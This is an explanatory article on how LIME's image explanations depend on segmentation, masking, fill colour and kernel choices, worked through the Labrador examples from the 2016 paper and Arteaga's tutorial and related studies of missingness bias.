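# How LIME's explanations of images depend on the way the image is perturbed: the Labrador example

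## How LIME explains an image classification

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains individual decisions of a machine-learning classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for both text and images. Given a photograph, LIME hides parts of it at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and highlights the parts whose presence seems to raise the probability of a given class. For a photograph of a Labrador, the result is the same photograph with a few patches marked as evidence for "Labrador". LIME is a post hoc explanation method, meaning that it is a separate procedure run after the classifier has been trained.

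Ten years later, people still use LIME a great deal. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) say this is because it works with any model and the idea behind it is intuitive. They also warn that the reliability of such explanations depends on design choices that people often treat as implementation details. These choices include where to cut the image into patches, what to paint over a hidden patch, and how many random variants to try.

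### What the classifier outputs

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one number for each class in its repertoire. The raw numbers are called logits: scores that can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the logit of class i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the classes. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one.

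Because the class probabilities add up to 1, a patch can look like evidence against one class in LIME's explanation merely because it is evidence for another. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If hiding a patch lowers the first logit to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probabilities become about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The second class's probability rises by 18 percentage points although its logit stayed the same.

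LIME's Python package requires the user to supply a function that takes images and returns class probabilities. If the network outputs logits, the user has to add a softmax step, as in one of the code samples in Snyk's *How to use the lime.wrappers.scikit_image.SegmentationAlgorithm function in lime*.

### From photograph to highlighted patches

LIME first segments the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. Single pixels would be poor units because many pixels contribute to a class together, so changing a few at random would probably barely change the prediction, as Verena Haunschmid explains in the pages on images she wrote for the *LIME* chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The package's default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position, and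 groups the points around dense spots. In one example in *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the image is divided into 72 superpixels.

Next, LIME generates masks. A mask is a list with one entry per superpixel, which is 1 if the superpixel is shown and 0 if it is hidden. The package sets each entry to 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. With 72 superpixels, about 95 masks in 100 will hide between 28 and 44 of them. The 2016 paper instead describes choosing at random how many superpixels to keep, and then which ones. That method produces nearly intact images about as often as nearly blank ones, while the package's method hardly ever produces either kind.

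LIME turns each mask into a perturbed image by covering the hidden superpixels with a fill, which might be grey, black, or the average colour of the area it covers. It then runs the classifier on every perturbed image and records the probability of the class being explained. In an example from XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, the classifier assigns its top class a probability of 0.833 for a photograph of a parrot and 0.648 when the superpixels over the parrot's head are hidden. Hiding less important regions barely changes the probability.

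One such drop explains little, because a random mask hides dozens of superpixels at once and any of them could be responsible. So LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the recorded probability from the mask alone. The surrogate is usually linear, which means it adds a constant and one coefficient, the superpixel weight, for each superpixel that the mask shows. A locality kernel gives more influence in the fit to perturbed images that are closer to the original.

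There is a fairly clean way to read a superpixel weight. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what it tends to when LIME draws very many masks and the kernel is so wide that all of them count equally:

weight of superpixel j = 2 · (E[f | j shown] − E[f])

Here f is the class probability and E[f] is its average over the random masks. Since the coin is fair, E[f] lies halfway between the average with superpixel j shown and the average with it hidden, so the right-hand side is the difference between those two averages. A weight of 0.1 would mean that showing the superpixel raises the probability by ten percentage points on average, with the other superpixels shown or hidden at random. The formula is more complicated for the narrower kernels used in practice, but this is still the right way to think about the weight.

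Finally LIME displays the superpixels with the largest positive weights, usually five, and the user looks at where they fall.

### The objective

The 2016 paper states the whole procedure as an optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The image to explain is x, and ξ(x) is its explanation. The classifier is f, and f(x) is the probability it assigns to the class being explained. G is a family of simple models, and g is one of them. L measures how badly g approximates f in the neighbourhood of x, πₓ defines that neighbourhood, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. LIME therefore chooses the model that best approximates the classifier near this image while staying simple enough for a person to read.

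For L, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the perturbed images. Each of them appears in two forms, as the picture z that goes into the classifier and as the mask z′ that goes into the surrogate. The surrogate is g(z′) = w · z′, where w is the list of superpixel weights. The locality kernel is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

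where D is a distance between the original and the perturbed image (for pictures the paper suggests the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences) and σ is the kernel width. A small σ means that only slightly altered images count for much.

The penalty Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K nonzero weights and infinite for any other. Solving the resulting optimization problem exactly is intractable, so LIME first selects K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares. In the published Labrador example, K is 10.

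Unlike the paper, the package measures distance between masks rather than pictures. D is the cosine distance between a mask and the all-ones mask of the original, which equals 1 − √(1 − s/d) when the mask hides s of d superpixels. The package's kernel is exp(−D² / (2 · 0.25²)), with a 2 in the denominator that the paper's formula lacks. A perturbed image therefore gets an influence of 0.98 if a tenth of its superpixels are hidden, 0.50 if half are hidden, and 0.02 if nine tenths are hidden. Because the coin flips mostly produce images with about half their superpixels hidden, such images make up almost all of the "local" neighbourhood in the default setup.

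Garreau and Mardaoui also note that this influence depends only on how many superpixels a mask hides, not on which ones. By LIME's measure, covering a dog's face leaves the image as close to the original as covering the same number of superpixels of lawn.

### Settings and defaults

The table compares the paper's choices for images with the package's defaults. The defaults come from uithub's plain-text copy of the source code, and they match the function signatures in the official LIME documentation wherever the documentation gives a value.

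| Setting | 2016 paper | Python package default |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | any standard superpixel algorithm | quickshift (kernel size 4, maximum distance 200, ratio 0.2) |
| Fill | grey | mean colour of each superpixel |
| Masks | random number of superpixels kept, then a random choice of which | each superpixel shown with probability ½ |
| Perturbed images | N, left to the user | 1,000, including the unaltered original |
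| Distance | L2 between images | cosine between masks |
| Kernel width | σ, no value given | 0.25 |
| Surrogate | Lasso picks K superpixels, then least squares | ridge regression with penalty 1 on all superpixels |
| Classes explained | top three in the example | top five |
| Superpixels displayed | up to 10 in the example | the five largest positive weights |

LIME fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients a little but sets none to zero. With around 100 superpixels and 1,000 perturbed images, the shrinkage is small enough that Garreau and Mardaoui ignore it in their analysis. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) treat 1,000 images as typical for one explanation.

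Understanding what the package does requires reading the code as well as the documentation. According to a comment in the source, the fill setting uses the mean colour of the image, but the code below it computes a separate mean for every superpixel. The official documentation page has only "TODO" for that setting. It is also easy to miss that each run draws new masks unless the user fixes a seed, so two people with the same photograph, network and defaults can get different weights.

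These defaults seem unlikely to change soon. In May 2025, the *Lime* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the repository's last change as 25 July 2024. Users do override the defaults, though, and still call the method LIME. One public project among Snyk's samples sets quickshift's kernel size to 1, uses zero as the fill colour and draws 10,000 perturbed images. Telnoff and colleagues fill with black, use Euclidean distance with a kernel width of 1, drop the regression penalty, and vary the number of perturbed images from 100 to 8,000.

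The kernel width is perhaps the least justified of these settings. Molnar, writing about LIME for tabular data, says there is no good way to find the best width and shows that changing it can reverse an explanation. For images, the LIME code uses a width of 0.25, with no stated reason.

### Why perturb the image at all

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wanted a method that works on any classifier, as they explain in their plain-language introduction, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*. Such a method can't assume anything about a model's internals, so it has to change the input and observe the output. LIME needs no gradients or access to the network's layers, and the same procedure runs on a random forest, a neural network, or a commercial service that returns only probabilities. Some rival techniques for images work only with particular network architectures.

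The authors see a second benefit in perturbing the input. The person doing it can choose units that mean something to people, such as words or patches of a picture, even if the classifier computes with something far less readable.

LIME has to run the classifier on every perturbed image, and in 2016 explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took around ten minutes. A more serious drawback is that all the evidence comes from the classifier's outputs on perturbed images, so anything odd about the perturbation also goes into the regression.

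### The limits its authors stated

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses, one of which comes from the use of superpixels. Some model behaviour cannot be described in terms of which patches are present or absent. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no set of superpixels can account for the label.

The other weakness is that the surrogate is linear. If the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when both of a dog's eyes are visible and 0 otherwise, with each eye in its own superpixel. A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations of visible and hidden eyes, counted equally, gives each eye a weight of 0.5 and has a constant of −0.25. It predicts 0.75 for the untouched photograph, where the classifier outputs 1,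 and −0.25 with both eyes hidden, which is not a possible probability. The weights correctly pick out the eyes, but they also suggest that showing one eye raises the output half as much as showing both, when the classifier still outputs 0 with only one eye visible.

The authors' remedy was to measure how well the surrogate fits the perturbed images and to show the user that number. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) is stricter, arguing that if the fit is poor, the coefficients do not reliably summarize the model and nobody should treat them as explanations. The package computes the fit as R², the share of the variation in the recorded probabilities that the surrogate reproduces (two thirds in the toy case). But it stores this value in a separate field, and the function that prepares the highlighted picture returns only the picture and the outline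 of the chosen patches, so users see the value only if they look it up.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) describe LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", the variation that comes from choosing masks at random, because the kernel gives little weight to samples far from the original. That reason is weaker for the package's coin-flip masks. With 72 superpixels, roughly 95 in 100 perturbed images get a weight between 0.32 and 0.68, so the kernel has few distant samples to suppress. Ribeiro and colleagues left the question of how many samples an explanation needs to future work.

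## The Labrador example worked through

Two photographs circulate as LIME's Labrador example. The one in the 2016 paper shows a dog with an acoustic guitar, and Labrador is only the third most probable class. The other, from a tutorial by Cristian Arteaga, shows a dog and a cat, and Labrador is the most probable class by a wide margin. The guitar photograph is more useful for seeing how a model divides probability among classes, but the tutorial is better for checking how reliable an explanation is, because Arteaga published every coefficient behind the highlighted picture.

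### The dog with the guitar

Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on Google's Inception network. The network's three most probable classes for their photograph were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), which left 0.23 for all the other classes together. The top class was wrong, since the guitar is acoustic, but the three probabilities were close. The logits of electric guitar and Labrador differ by only 0.42, the natural logarithm of 0.32/0.21.

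LIME explains each class separately, so the paper shows three explanations of the same photograph. Each keeps up to ten superpixels with positive weights and greys out the rest. The one for electric guitar keeps the fretboard, the one for acoustic guitar keeps much of the instrument's body, and the one for Labrador keeps the dog's face. The paper calls these regions "quite natural to humans" and attributes the confusion between the two guitars to the fretboard. It concludes that such explanations increase trust in the classifier even when its top class is wrong, because they show that the classifier is "not acting in an unreasonable manner".

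The explanation for "Labrador" sensibly highlights the dog's face. The claim that the fretboard explains the confusion between acoustic and electric guitars is less well supported, because acoustic guitars have fretboards too. The explanation for "electric guitar" shows that the fretboard raises the probability of that class. To account for the confusion, it would also have to show that the fretboard raises the probability of electric guitar more than it raises that of acoustic guitar, and it doesn't.

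One could test this by explaining the difference between the two probabilities. Today's Python package fits every class on the same masks with the same ridge regression, and the weights from such a fit are linear in the recorded probabilities. Subtracting each superpixel's acoustic weight from its electric weight therefore gives exactly its weight for the difference. The paper's procedure is less convenient, since Lasso can pick a different set of ten superpixels for each class.

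### Why hiding the guitar can raise the Labrador probability

The paper gives only the probabilities for the intact photograph. In slides for a November 2016 talk, Ribeiro and colleagues also gave the Labrador probability for three perturbed copies: 0.92, 0.001 and 0.34. Sameer Singh, one of those colleagues, reused these numbers in a lecture, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*. The slide has the same layout as the tree-frog example in the introductory article by Ribeiro and colleagues, where hidden parts turn grey.

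Two of the three copies scored higher than the original's 0.21. Competition between classes under softmax can produce such a rise, and in the intact photograph the two guitar classes hold 0.56 of the probability. Suppose that covering the guitar eliminates both guitar classes and leaves every other logit alone. The Labrador probability becomes

0.21 / (1 − 0.32 − 0.24) = 0.21 / 0.44 ≈ 0.48

So it more than doubles, although the network has found no new evidence of a dog.

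Removing the guitar classes can't fully explain the copy that scored 0.92. With both guitar classes gone and nothing else changed, Labrador would have 0.21 against 0.23 for the remaining classes, a ratio of about 0.9. At a probability of 0.92, the ratio is 11.5. The perturbation must also have lowered the remaining classes, raised the Labrador logit, or both. If the remaining classes' logits stayed the same, the Labrador logit rose by about 2.5. Either change is plausible, because every logit depends on the whole picture, including the grey patches. Some of the remaining classes may also be objects that people photograph with guitars, so hiding the guitar would lower their logits too.

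The copies' scores also constrain the surrogate's weights. In a linear surrogate, hiding superpixels subtracts the sum of their weights from the predicted probability. For the surrogate to match both the original's 0.21 and the copy's 0.92, the weights of the superpixels hidden in that copy would have to sum to −0.71. For the copy that scored 0.001, the weights of the hidden superpixels would have to sum to only +0.21.

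The 0.92 copy probably hides the guitar. If so, the guitar counts heavily against Labrador. The published explanation leaves this out because it displays only positive weights. It shows readers that the dog's face supports the Labrador class, but not why Labrador came third.

### The dog and the cat

Arteaga's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Image Classification with LIME* uses InceptionV3, a later network in the same family, with 1,000 classes. In the article, the network assigns a probability of 82.2% to Labrador retriever and 1.5% to golden retriever, the runner-up. The companion notebook, *Interpretable Machine Learning with LIME for Image Classification*, contains the code and its printed outputs, in which the Labrador probability is 82.7%. A change of software version could explain the difference. The numbers below come from the notebook.

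Labrador faces much less competition from other classes in this network. The five most probable classes are all dog breeds, and eliminating golden retriever would raise Labrador's probability only from 0.827 to 0.840. About 0.13 of the probability is spread over the 995 classes outside the top five, so rival classes can still matter collectively, but no single class competes with Labrador as the guitar did.

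Arteaga rebuilds LIME from general-purpose Python libraries instead of calling the LIME package. The code resizes the photograph to 299 by 299 pixels and segments it with quickshift, using the LIME package's default settings, which gives 68 superpixels. It then draws 150 random masks, each of which shows or hides each superpixel with equal probability. The first mask happens to show 34 of the 68.

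The locality kernel is also the package's default, but the regression is ordinary linear regression with no penalty. Arteaga says that real applications should use more than 150 masks.

The code sorts the 68 coefficients and displays the four largest. These are the top seven and the lowest:

| Rank | Superpixel | Coefficient | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.52121 | yes |
| 2 | 8 | 0.18122 | yes |
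| 3 | 29 | 0.14881 | yes |
| 4 | 13 | 0.10357 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | 0.10354 | no |
| 6 | 31 | 0.10113 | no |
| 7 | 66 | 0.09252 | no |
| 68 | 27 | −0.17025 | no |

Superpixel 24 has by far the largest coefficient, almost three times that of superpixel 8. Superpixel 13 is the last one highlighted, with a coefficient only 0.00002 higher than that of superpixel 2 and less than 0.003 higher than that of superpixel 31. This near-tie would not matter if Arteaga had chosen to display three patches or six, but the number of patches is a display setting with no particular justification.

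Arteaga writes that the tutorial ranks the coefficients by magnitude, but its code sorts them by signed value. If they were ranked by magnitude, superpixel 27, with a coefficient of −0.170, would come third and replace superpixel 13 in the picture. Sorting by signed value makes sense if the aim is to show evidence for Labrador, but the picture then leaves out the strongest evidence against it, as the Labrador explanation in the 2016 paper does. The notebook shows the superpixels' outlines without their numbers, so a reader can't tell whether superpixel 27 covers part of the cat, the background or the dog.

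Kraan's *Explainable AI*, a similar tutorial about a photograph of a toucan, also highlights four patches but gets them from a decision tree. A tree's importance scores have no sign, so a patch that lowers the toucan probability could be highlighted alongside patches that raise it.

### What the largest coefficient means

The coefficient of 0.521 is weak evidence that hiding only superpixel 24 would lower the Labrador probability from 0.83 to about 0.31, and Arteaga doesn't test this. The coefficient describes the superpixel's effect in copies with about half of the picture hidden, since coin-flip masks produce hardly any others. A patch may determine the network's prediction when much of the dog is already missing, yet be largely redundant when the rest of the dog is visible.

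The 68 coefficients add up to 1.52, so the surrogate predicts that the intact photograph scores 1.52 higher than a copy with everything hidden. The real difference can't exceed 0.827, because the intact photograph scores 0.827 and no probability is below zero. The surrogate's prediction must therefore be wrong for at least one of the two images, which is a reason to treat its coefficients with caution. Chance may account for part of the excess, since small errors in 68 coefficients accumulate.

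Averaged over the half-hidden copies, the Labrador probability is about 0.52 higher with superpixel 24 visible than with it hidden. The average with it hidden can't be negative, so the average with it visible must be at least about 0.52. This supports a more modest reading, that the network still leans towards Labrador with half of the photograph hidden, provided that superpixel 24 is visible.

### How safe each place in the ranking is

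InceptionV3 always gives the same perturbed image the same probability here, so the uncertainty comes from the random choice of masks. Superpixels interact in ways that a linear surrogate can't represent, and some of the effect of these interactions ends up in the coefficients, differently for each set of masks. A standard error estimates how much a coefficient would typically vary because of this.

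For ordinary regression on coin-flip masks there is a simple approximation. The surrogate has 69 parameters, one for each superpixel plus a constant, which leaves 150 − 69 = 81 samples' worth of information about the error. Each mask entry has a variance of ¼. Ignoring the kernel weights, which would increase the result slightly, this gives

standard error ≈ σ / √(81 · ¼) = σ / 4.5

where σ is the residual standard deviation, the typical gap between the recorded probability and the surrogate's prediction after allowing for the number of parameters.

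The notebook doesn't print σ, but we can estimate a rough upper limit for the standard error from the coefficients. The coefficient of a superpixel with no effect would typically differ from zero by about one standard error. The four coefficients farthest from zero belong to superpixels 24, 8, 27 and 29, and the root mean square of the other 64 is 0.050. Any real effects among those 64 would increase this figure, so the standard error is probably not much above 0.05. Leaving out only superpixel 24 gives 0.060, which changes little in what follows. A standard error of 0.05 corresponds to a σ of about 0.22, which is plausible for errors in predicting a probability.

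To compare two superpixels, one needs the standard error of the difference between their coefficients, which is about √2 times as large, or 0.07.

- **First place.** Superpixel 24 leads superpixel 8 by 0.34, almost five standard errors. New masks would very rarely reverse that.
- **Fourth place.** Superpixel 13 leads superpixel 2 by 0.000023, about one three-thousandth of a standard error. With new masks, either could come out ahead.

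The uncertainty about fourth place extends beyond superpixels 13 and 2. Another 21 superpixels have coefficients within one standard error below superpixel 13's. Even if the true standard error were a tenth of the estimated 0.05, the order of superpixels 13 and 2 would still be arbitrary.

Superpixels 8 and 29, in second and third place, are 3.6 and 3.0 standard errors above zero, so they probably support Labrador, even allowing for the number of superpixels compared. Their places in the top four are less certain, because superpixel 8 is only about 1.1 standard errors above superpixel 2, the highest-ranked superpixel left out, and superpixel 29 is only about 0.6 above it.

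Superpixel 13's weight is 2.1 standard errors above zero. That would look like decent evidence of an effect if someone had chosen the superpixel in advance, but LIME picked it from many. Among 67 superpixels with no effect, about one would have a weight that many standard errors above zero by chance.

More masks would shrink these errors, as Arteaga's advice implies. With 1,000 masks, the divisor in the formula rises from 4.5 to about 15. That would make second and third place much more reliable, but it might not help with fourth. If the underlying weights of superpixels 13 and 2 are nearly as close as the fitted ones, 1,000 masks would not be enough to separate them.

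Kraan warns that nothing in the procedure checks how well the surrogate fits, and Arteaga's notebook has no such check. An R² of 0.5 on the masks used for the fit would mean almost nothing, because an ordinary regression with 68 coefficients and only 150 samples reproduces about 46% of the variation in pure random numbers (68/149). Testing the surrogate on masks it was not fitted to would be fairer.

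### Black on the screen, grey in the network

The notebook contains a discrepancy that is easy to overlook, because the pictures look right. InceptionV3 takes pixel values from −1 to 1, while image files loaded for display usually run from 0 to 1. Arteaga therefore rescales the photograph at the start:

network value = 2 · (display value − 0.5)

The code hides a superpixel by setting its pixels to zero, and the colour this produces depends on the scale. To display an example of a perturbed image, the notebook first converts the photograph back to the 0-to-1 scale, where zero is black, so the reader sees a dog with black patches. But the network received a dog with mid-grey patches, because the notebook hides superpixels on the −1-to-1 scale when it runs the classifier. Setting the pixels to −1 would have made these patches black.

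The code runs and the regression is valid, but all 68 coefficients compare a visible superpixel with a mid-grey one, not a black one. The two comparisons could differ a good deal for a dark feature such as a dog's nose, because black paint would change it very little while mid-grey would hide it. Anyone who reproduced the tutorial from its pictures, by painting black patches onto the photograph before rescaling, would be running a different experiment.

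Mid-grey is closer than black to the 2016 paper's fill. The notebook's readers could hardly guess this from the picture. They might think black is normal, since Kraan describes filling the hidden areas with "a solid black color".

The rescaling may also have affected the superpixels, because the notebook passes the −1-to-1 version of the photograph to quickshift, which groups pixels partly by colour. With the original colours and the same settings, quickshift might have drawn different boundaries, leaving no superpixel 24 to compare with.

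### Is the network "doing a good job"?

Arteaga concludes from the four highlighted patches that InceptionV3 "is doing a good job predicting the labrador class" for this photograph, and that LIME can increase confidence in a model in this way. Ribeiro and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the image of the dog with the guitar.

The numbers support part of it. One region affects the Labrador probability far more than chance variation in the random masks could easily produce. If that region lies on the dog, then the network is using the dog, at least in copies where mid-grey replaces about half the picture. This matters because a network could in principle have reached 0.827 from the background.

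The other three patches add less than the picture suggests. All four appear at full brightness, so a viewer can't see that the first coefficient is five times the fourth, or that the fourth patch was chosen over the next by a margin of only 0.00002. The random masks determined which of superpixels 13, 2 and 31 appeared as the fourth patch, and someone judging the network by eye would probably react differently if that patch fell on the cat or the floor.

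"Doing a good job" could also just mean that the network gave the right answer. The network's output of 0.827 was enough to show that, and the network produced it before LIME generated any masks.

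## What is painted over a hidden region

A text classifier accepts a sentence with a word missing, but most image networks need a value for every pixel. Both Labrador examples use convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the whole image and cannot skip missing pixels. The network therefore classifies LIME's fill along with the rest of the image, and changing the fill can change a superpixel's weight.

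Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, call removing a superpixel "an ill-defined procedure", and people who use LIME fill the hidden region with different colours. Ribeiro and colleagues use grey, the Python package uses the mean colour, and Telnoff and colleagues use black. The same number can also stand for different colours, so two papers that both report LIME with a zero fill can describe different experiments. The zeros in Arteaga's tutorial are mid-grey, but zero would be black for a network that takes values from 0 to 1, and the average colour of the training images for a network whose preprocessing subtracts that average.

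The fill varies just as much among related methods. According to *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, RISE (which also covers random parts of an image) uses black, the older occlusion sensitivity method uses grey, and others blur the region or generate new content for it. RISE also draws each mask on a coarse grid and scales it up, so the black fades in gradually at the edges.

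Black is a popular fill partly because inputs near zero are thought to be neutral, which may be true for a simple model. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) object that black is still an arbitrary choice if it covers only part of the image or if the network adds constant terms to its calculations. When a classifier reacts to the fill itself and not only to the absence of what the fill covers, they call the resulting error missingness bias.

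A fill can mislead by resembling what it covers, by revealing the object through its outline, or by suggesting another class.

### Fills that resemble what they cover

Mean colour is the fill most likely to leave a patch looking much the same. An out-of-focus lawn behind a dog is nearly uniform, so painting a piece of it with its mean colour changes very little. Small superpixels have the same problem, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

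Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, show how much the fill colour can matter, using a photograph of a husky divided into 11 superpixels. Inception v3 assigns the intact photograph a probability of 0.83 for "Eskimo dog". The probability falls to 0.77 when ten superpixels are hidden under their mean colours, and to 0.09 when the same ten are hidden under black.

Black does not necessarily give the true answer. Under black, the network's top class is Siberian husky at 0.59, and Siberian huskies look very like Eskimo dogs. The two classes together still have 0.68, so much of the apparent collapse is a shift between similar breeds. The 0.77 is also ambiguous, because the one visible superpixel may be nearly sufficient, or ten patches of averaged colour may still look like a dog in snow.

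Sokol and Flach then ran LIME twice on this photograph with the same random masks, once with the mean-colour fill and once with black. The two most important superpixels had weights of 0.409 and 0.326 with mean colour, and 0.299 and 0.332 with black, so their order reversed. Since the masks were identical, the fill alone caused the change.

In a larger experiment with Inception v3, Sokol and Flach compared eight fills on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Six were fixed colours (black, white, red, green, blue and pink), one was a random colour for each superpixel, and one was the mean colour. They cut each photograph into between 5 and 40 superpixels and hid 20 random patterns of them for each possible number of hidden superpixels. They then measured how much the probability of the original top class changed.

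The fixed and random colours all moved it by similar amounts. Mean colour moved it less, and the gap widened as the superpixels became smaller. Sokol and Flach conclude that LIME users should avoid mean colour because it does not remove information.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because it measures how much each fill changes the output, not how much a good fill should change it. A fill could also move the probability less because it disturbs the network less, which would be an advantage. Bright pink patches, for example, may lower the probability of "Labrador" partly because photographs of Labradors don't contain them.

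Mean colour turns the snow in the husky photograph into an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. Sokol and Flach take this as a reason to doubt the well-known conclusion of Ribeiro and colleagues that a classifier had relied on the snow behind a husky. But a fill that resembles snow pushes the weight of snow towards zero, so it could hide a reliance on snow but is a poor explanation for why LIME found one. Likewise, when mean colour is used on a photograph of a Labrador on a lawn, a low weight for the grass is weak evidence that the network does not rely on it.

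### Outlines that give the object away

A fill of a completely different colour can still reveal the hidden object by its outline. If a superpixel follows the outline of a pair of sunglasses, painting it grey produces a grey shape like a pair of sunglasses. This is a common risk with LIME because its superpixels tend to follow the edges of objects. Lindl and colleagues list revealing shapes among the reasons that LIME misses important superpixels. When they tried eight colour rules on a photograph of a band-aid, LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them.

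Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to isolate the effect of the mask's outline on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They covered the main object in a photograph with a mask of exactly its shape. In a second version, they cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the covered area the same but destroyed the outline.

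The second version also uncovers parts of the object, so the network should classify it more accurately. If the improvement is surprisingly small, that suggests the network was using the outline in the first version. For comparison, they used their own method, layer masking, which carries the mask through the network's layers and uses no fixed fill colour.

For sunglasses and obelisks, the advantage was much smaller with black or grey patches than with layer masking. Colour probably contributed, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks are often grey. The two problems will often occur together, and both leave evidence of the object in an image where LIME has recorded it as hidden.

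Training a network to tolerate grey patches doesn't necessarily help. Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the test with a ResNet-50 whose training images included grey patches. It handled missing regions much better in general, but its results for sunglasses still suggested that it was using the outline.

### Fills that suggest another class

A fill can also add evidence of its own. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) warns, in a passage on choosing reference values, that covering part of an image with green may provide evidence for the class "grass".

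Balasubramanian and Feizi found that when they painted black over a prairie grouse, ResNet-50 frequently classified the picture as a black grouse. It also tended to misclassify colourful bee-eaters as kites or vultures. In these cases the fill removes the bird's own features but also adds evidence for a different bird, so the network looks more dependent on the hidden region than it is.

### One guitar under three fills

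An invented example shows how much these effects can change an explanation. Suppose a photograph has two superpixels, a dog's face and a guitar, and the network has three classes: Labrador, guitar and other. The Labrador logit is 3 with the face visible and 0 with it hidden. The guitar logit is 3.4 with the guitar visible and 0 with it hidden. The "other" logit is always 0.

Two superpixels give four masks, which the example counts equally. A superpixel's weight is therefore the average Labrador probability when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. The clean fill works as LIME assumes. The leaking fill preserves the guitar's outline, so hiding the guitar lowers its logit only to 3. The suggestive fill removes the guitar properly, but hiding either the face or the guitar raises the logit for "other" to 4.

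| Labrador probability | Clean fill | Leaking fill | Suggestive fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and guitar visible | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| Only face visible | 0.909 | 0.488 | 0.265 |
| Only guitar visible | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| Neither visible | 0.333 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| **Weight of the face** | **+0.47** | **+0.40** | **+0.31** |
| **Weight of the guitar** | **−0.41** | **−0.05** | **+0.06** |

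For the clean fill, the calculation for the guitar is

(0.393 + 0.031)/2 − (0.909 + 0.333)/2 = 0.212 − 0.621 ≈ −0.41

The guitar counts strongly against "Labrador" because it is evidence for another class. With the leaking fill, most of that evidence remains when the guitar is hidden, so hiding it barely raises the score for "Labrador". A fill that closely resembled the guitar would have the same effect.

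Under the suggestive fill, LIME counts the guitar as evidence for a Labrador. In this example, the guitar gets a positive weight only because showing it leaves one fewer painted patch, and painted patches favour "other".

LIME usually displays only the regions with positive weights. With either the clean or the leaking fill, it would highlight only the face, although the guitar's weight differs by a factor of nearly eight between the two. With the suggestive fill, it would also highlight the guitar, which would exaggerate the difference from the other fills.

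Something similar happens with a real network in Balasubramanian and Feizi's example, a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tabby cat. With black or grey fills, LIME gave parts of the cat high positive weights for "Bernese mountain dog" and parts of the dog negative ones. With layer masking, the weights were much closer to what a person would expect. This is one photograph, and a person's expectations about the network may be wrong, but the result is what a suggestive fill should produce.

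### Explaining the logit instead of the probability

Ribeiro et al. and Arteaga fit the class probability. LIME can instead fit the class's logit, which is its score before softmax combines it with the scores of the competing classes. In the example, the Labrador logit depends only on the face, so the guitar's weight is 0 and the face's weight is 3 under all three fills.

This is an improvement for finding out what the network treats as evidence of a Labrador, but it doesn't explain why Labrador lost to guitar. The weight of −0.41 under the clean fill is informative because hiding the guitar lets the Labrador class win.

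For that question, one could fit the difference between the Labrador and guitar logits, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The guitar's weight is then −3.4 under the clean fill, −0.4 under the leaking fill and −3.4 under the suggestive fill. A fill that favours "other" can't distort this difference, because "other" isn't part of it, but a leaking outline still can. The difference can also be calculated when a commercial service returns only probabilities. Individual logits can't be recovered from those, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

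Fitting the logit solves the problem in the example only because none of the three fills directly affects the Labrador logit. Suppose the guitar is covered by a sandy brown patch that the network responds to as if it were fur, and the Labrador logit rises by 1. The guitar's weight for the logit is then −1. In a real network, every logit depends on the whole picture, including the painted regions, so some such effect is likely. The experiments by Jain and colleagues are relevant because their version of LIME fits the logit of the predicted class.

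### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues compared two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares and processes them as a set of separate items called tokens. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into a 14 by 14 grid of squares measuring 16 by 16 pixels. They painted the hidden squares black for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, which therefore needed no fill.

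Before looking at LIME, they examined how the networks' predictions change as squares of the image are hidden. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a partly hidden flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. ViT-S classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug.

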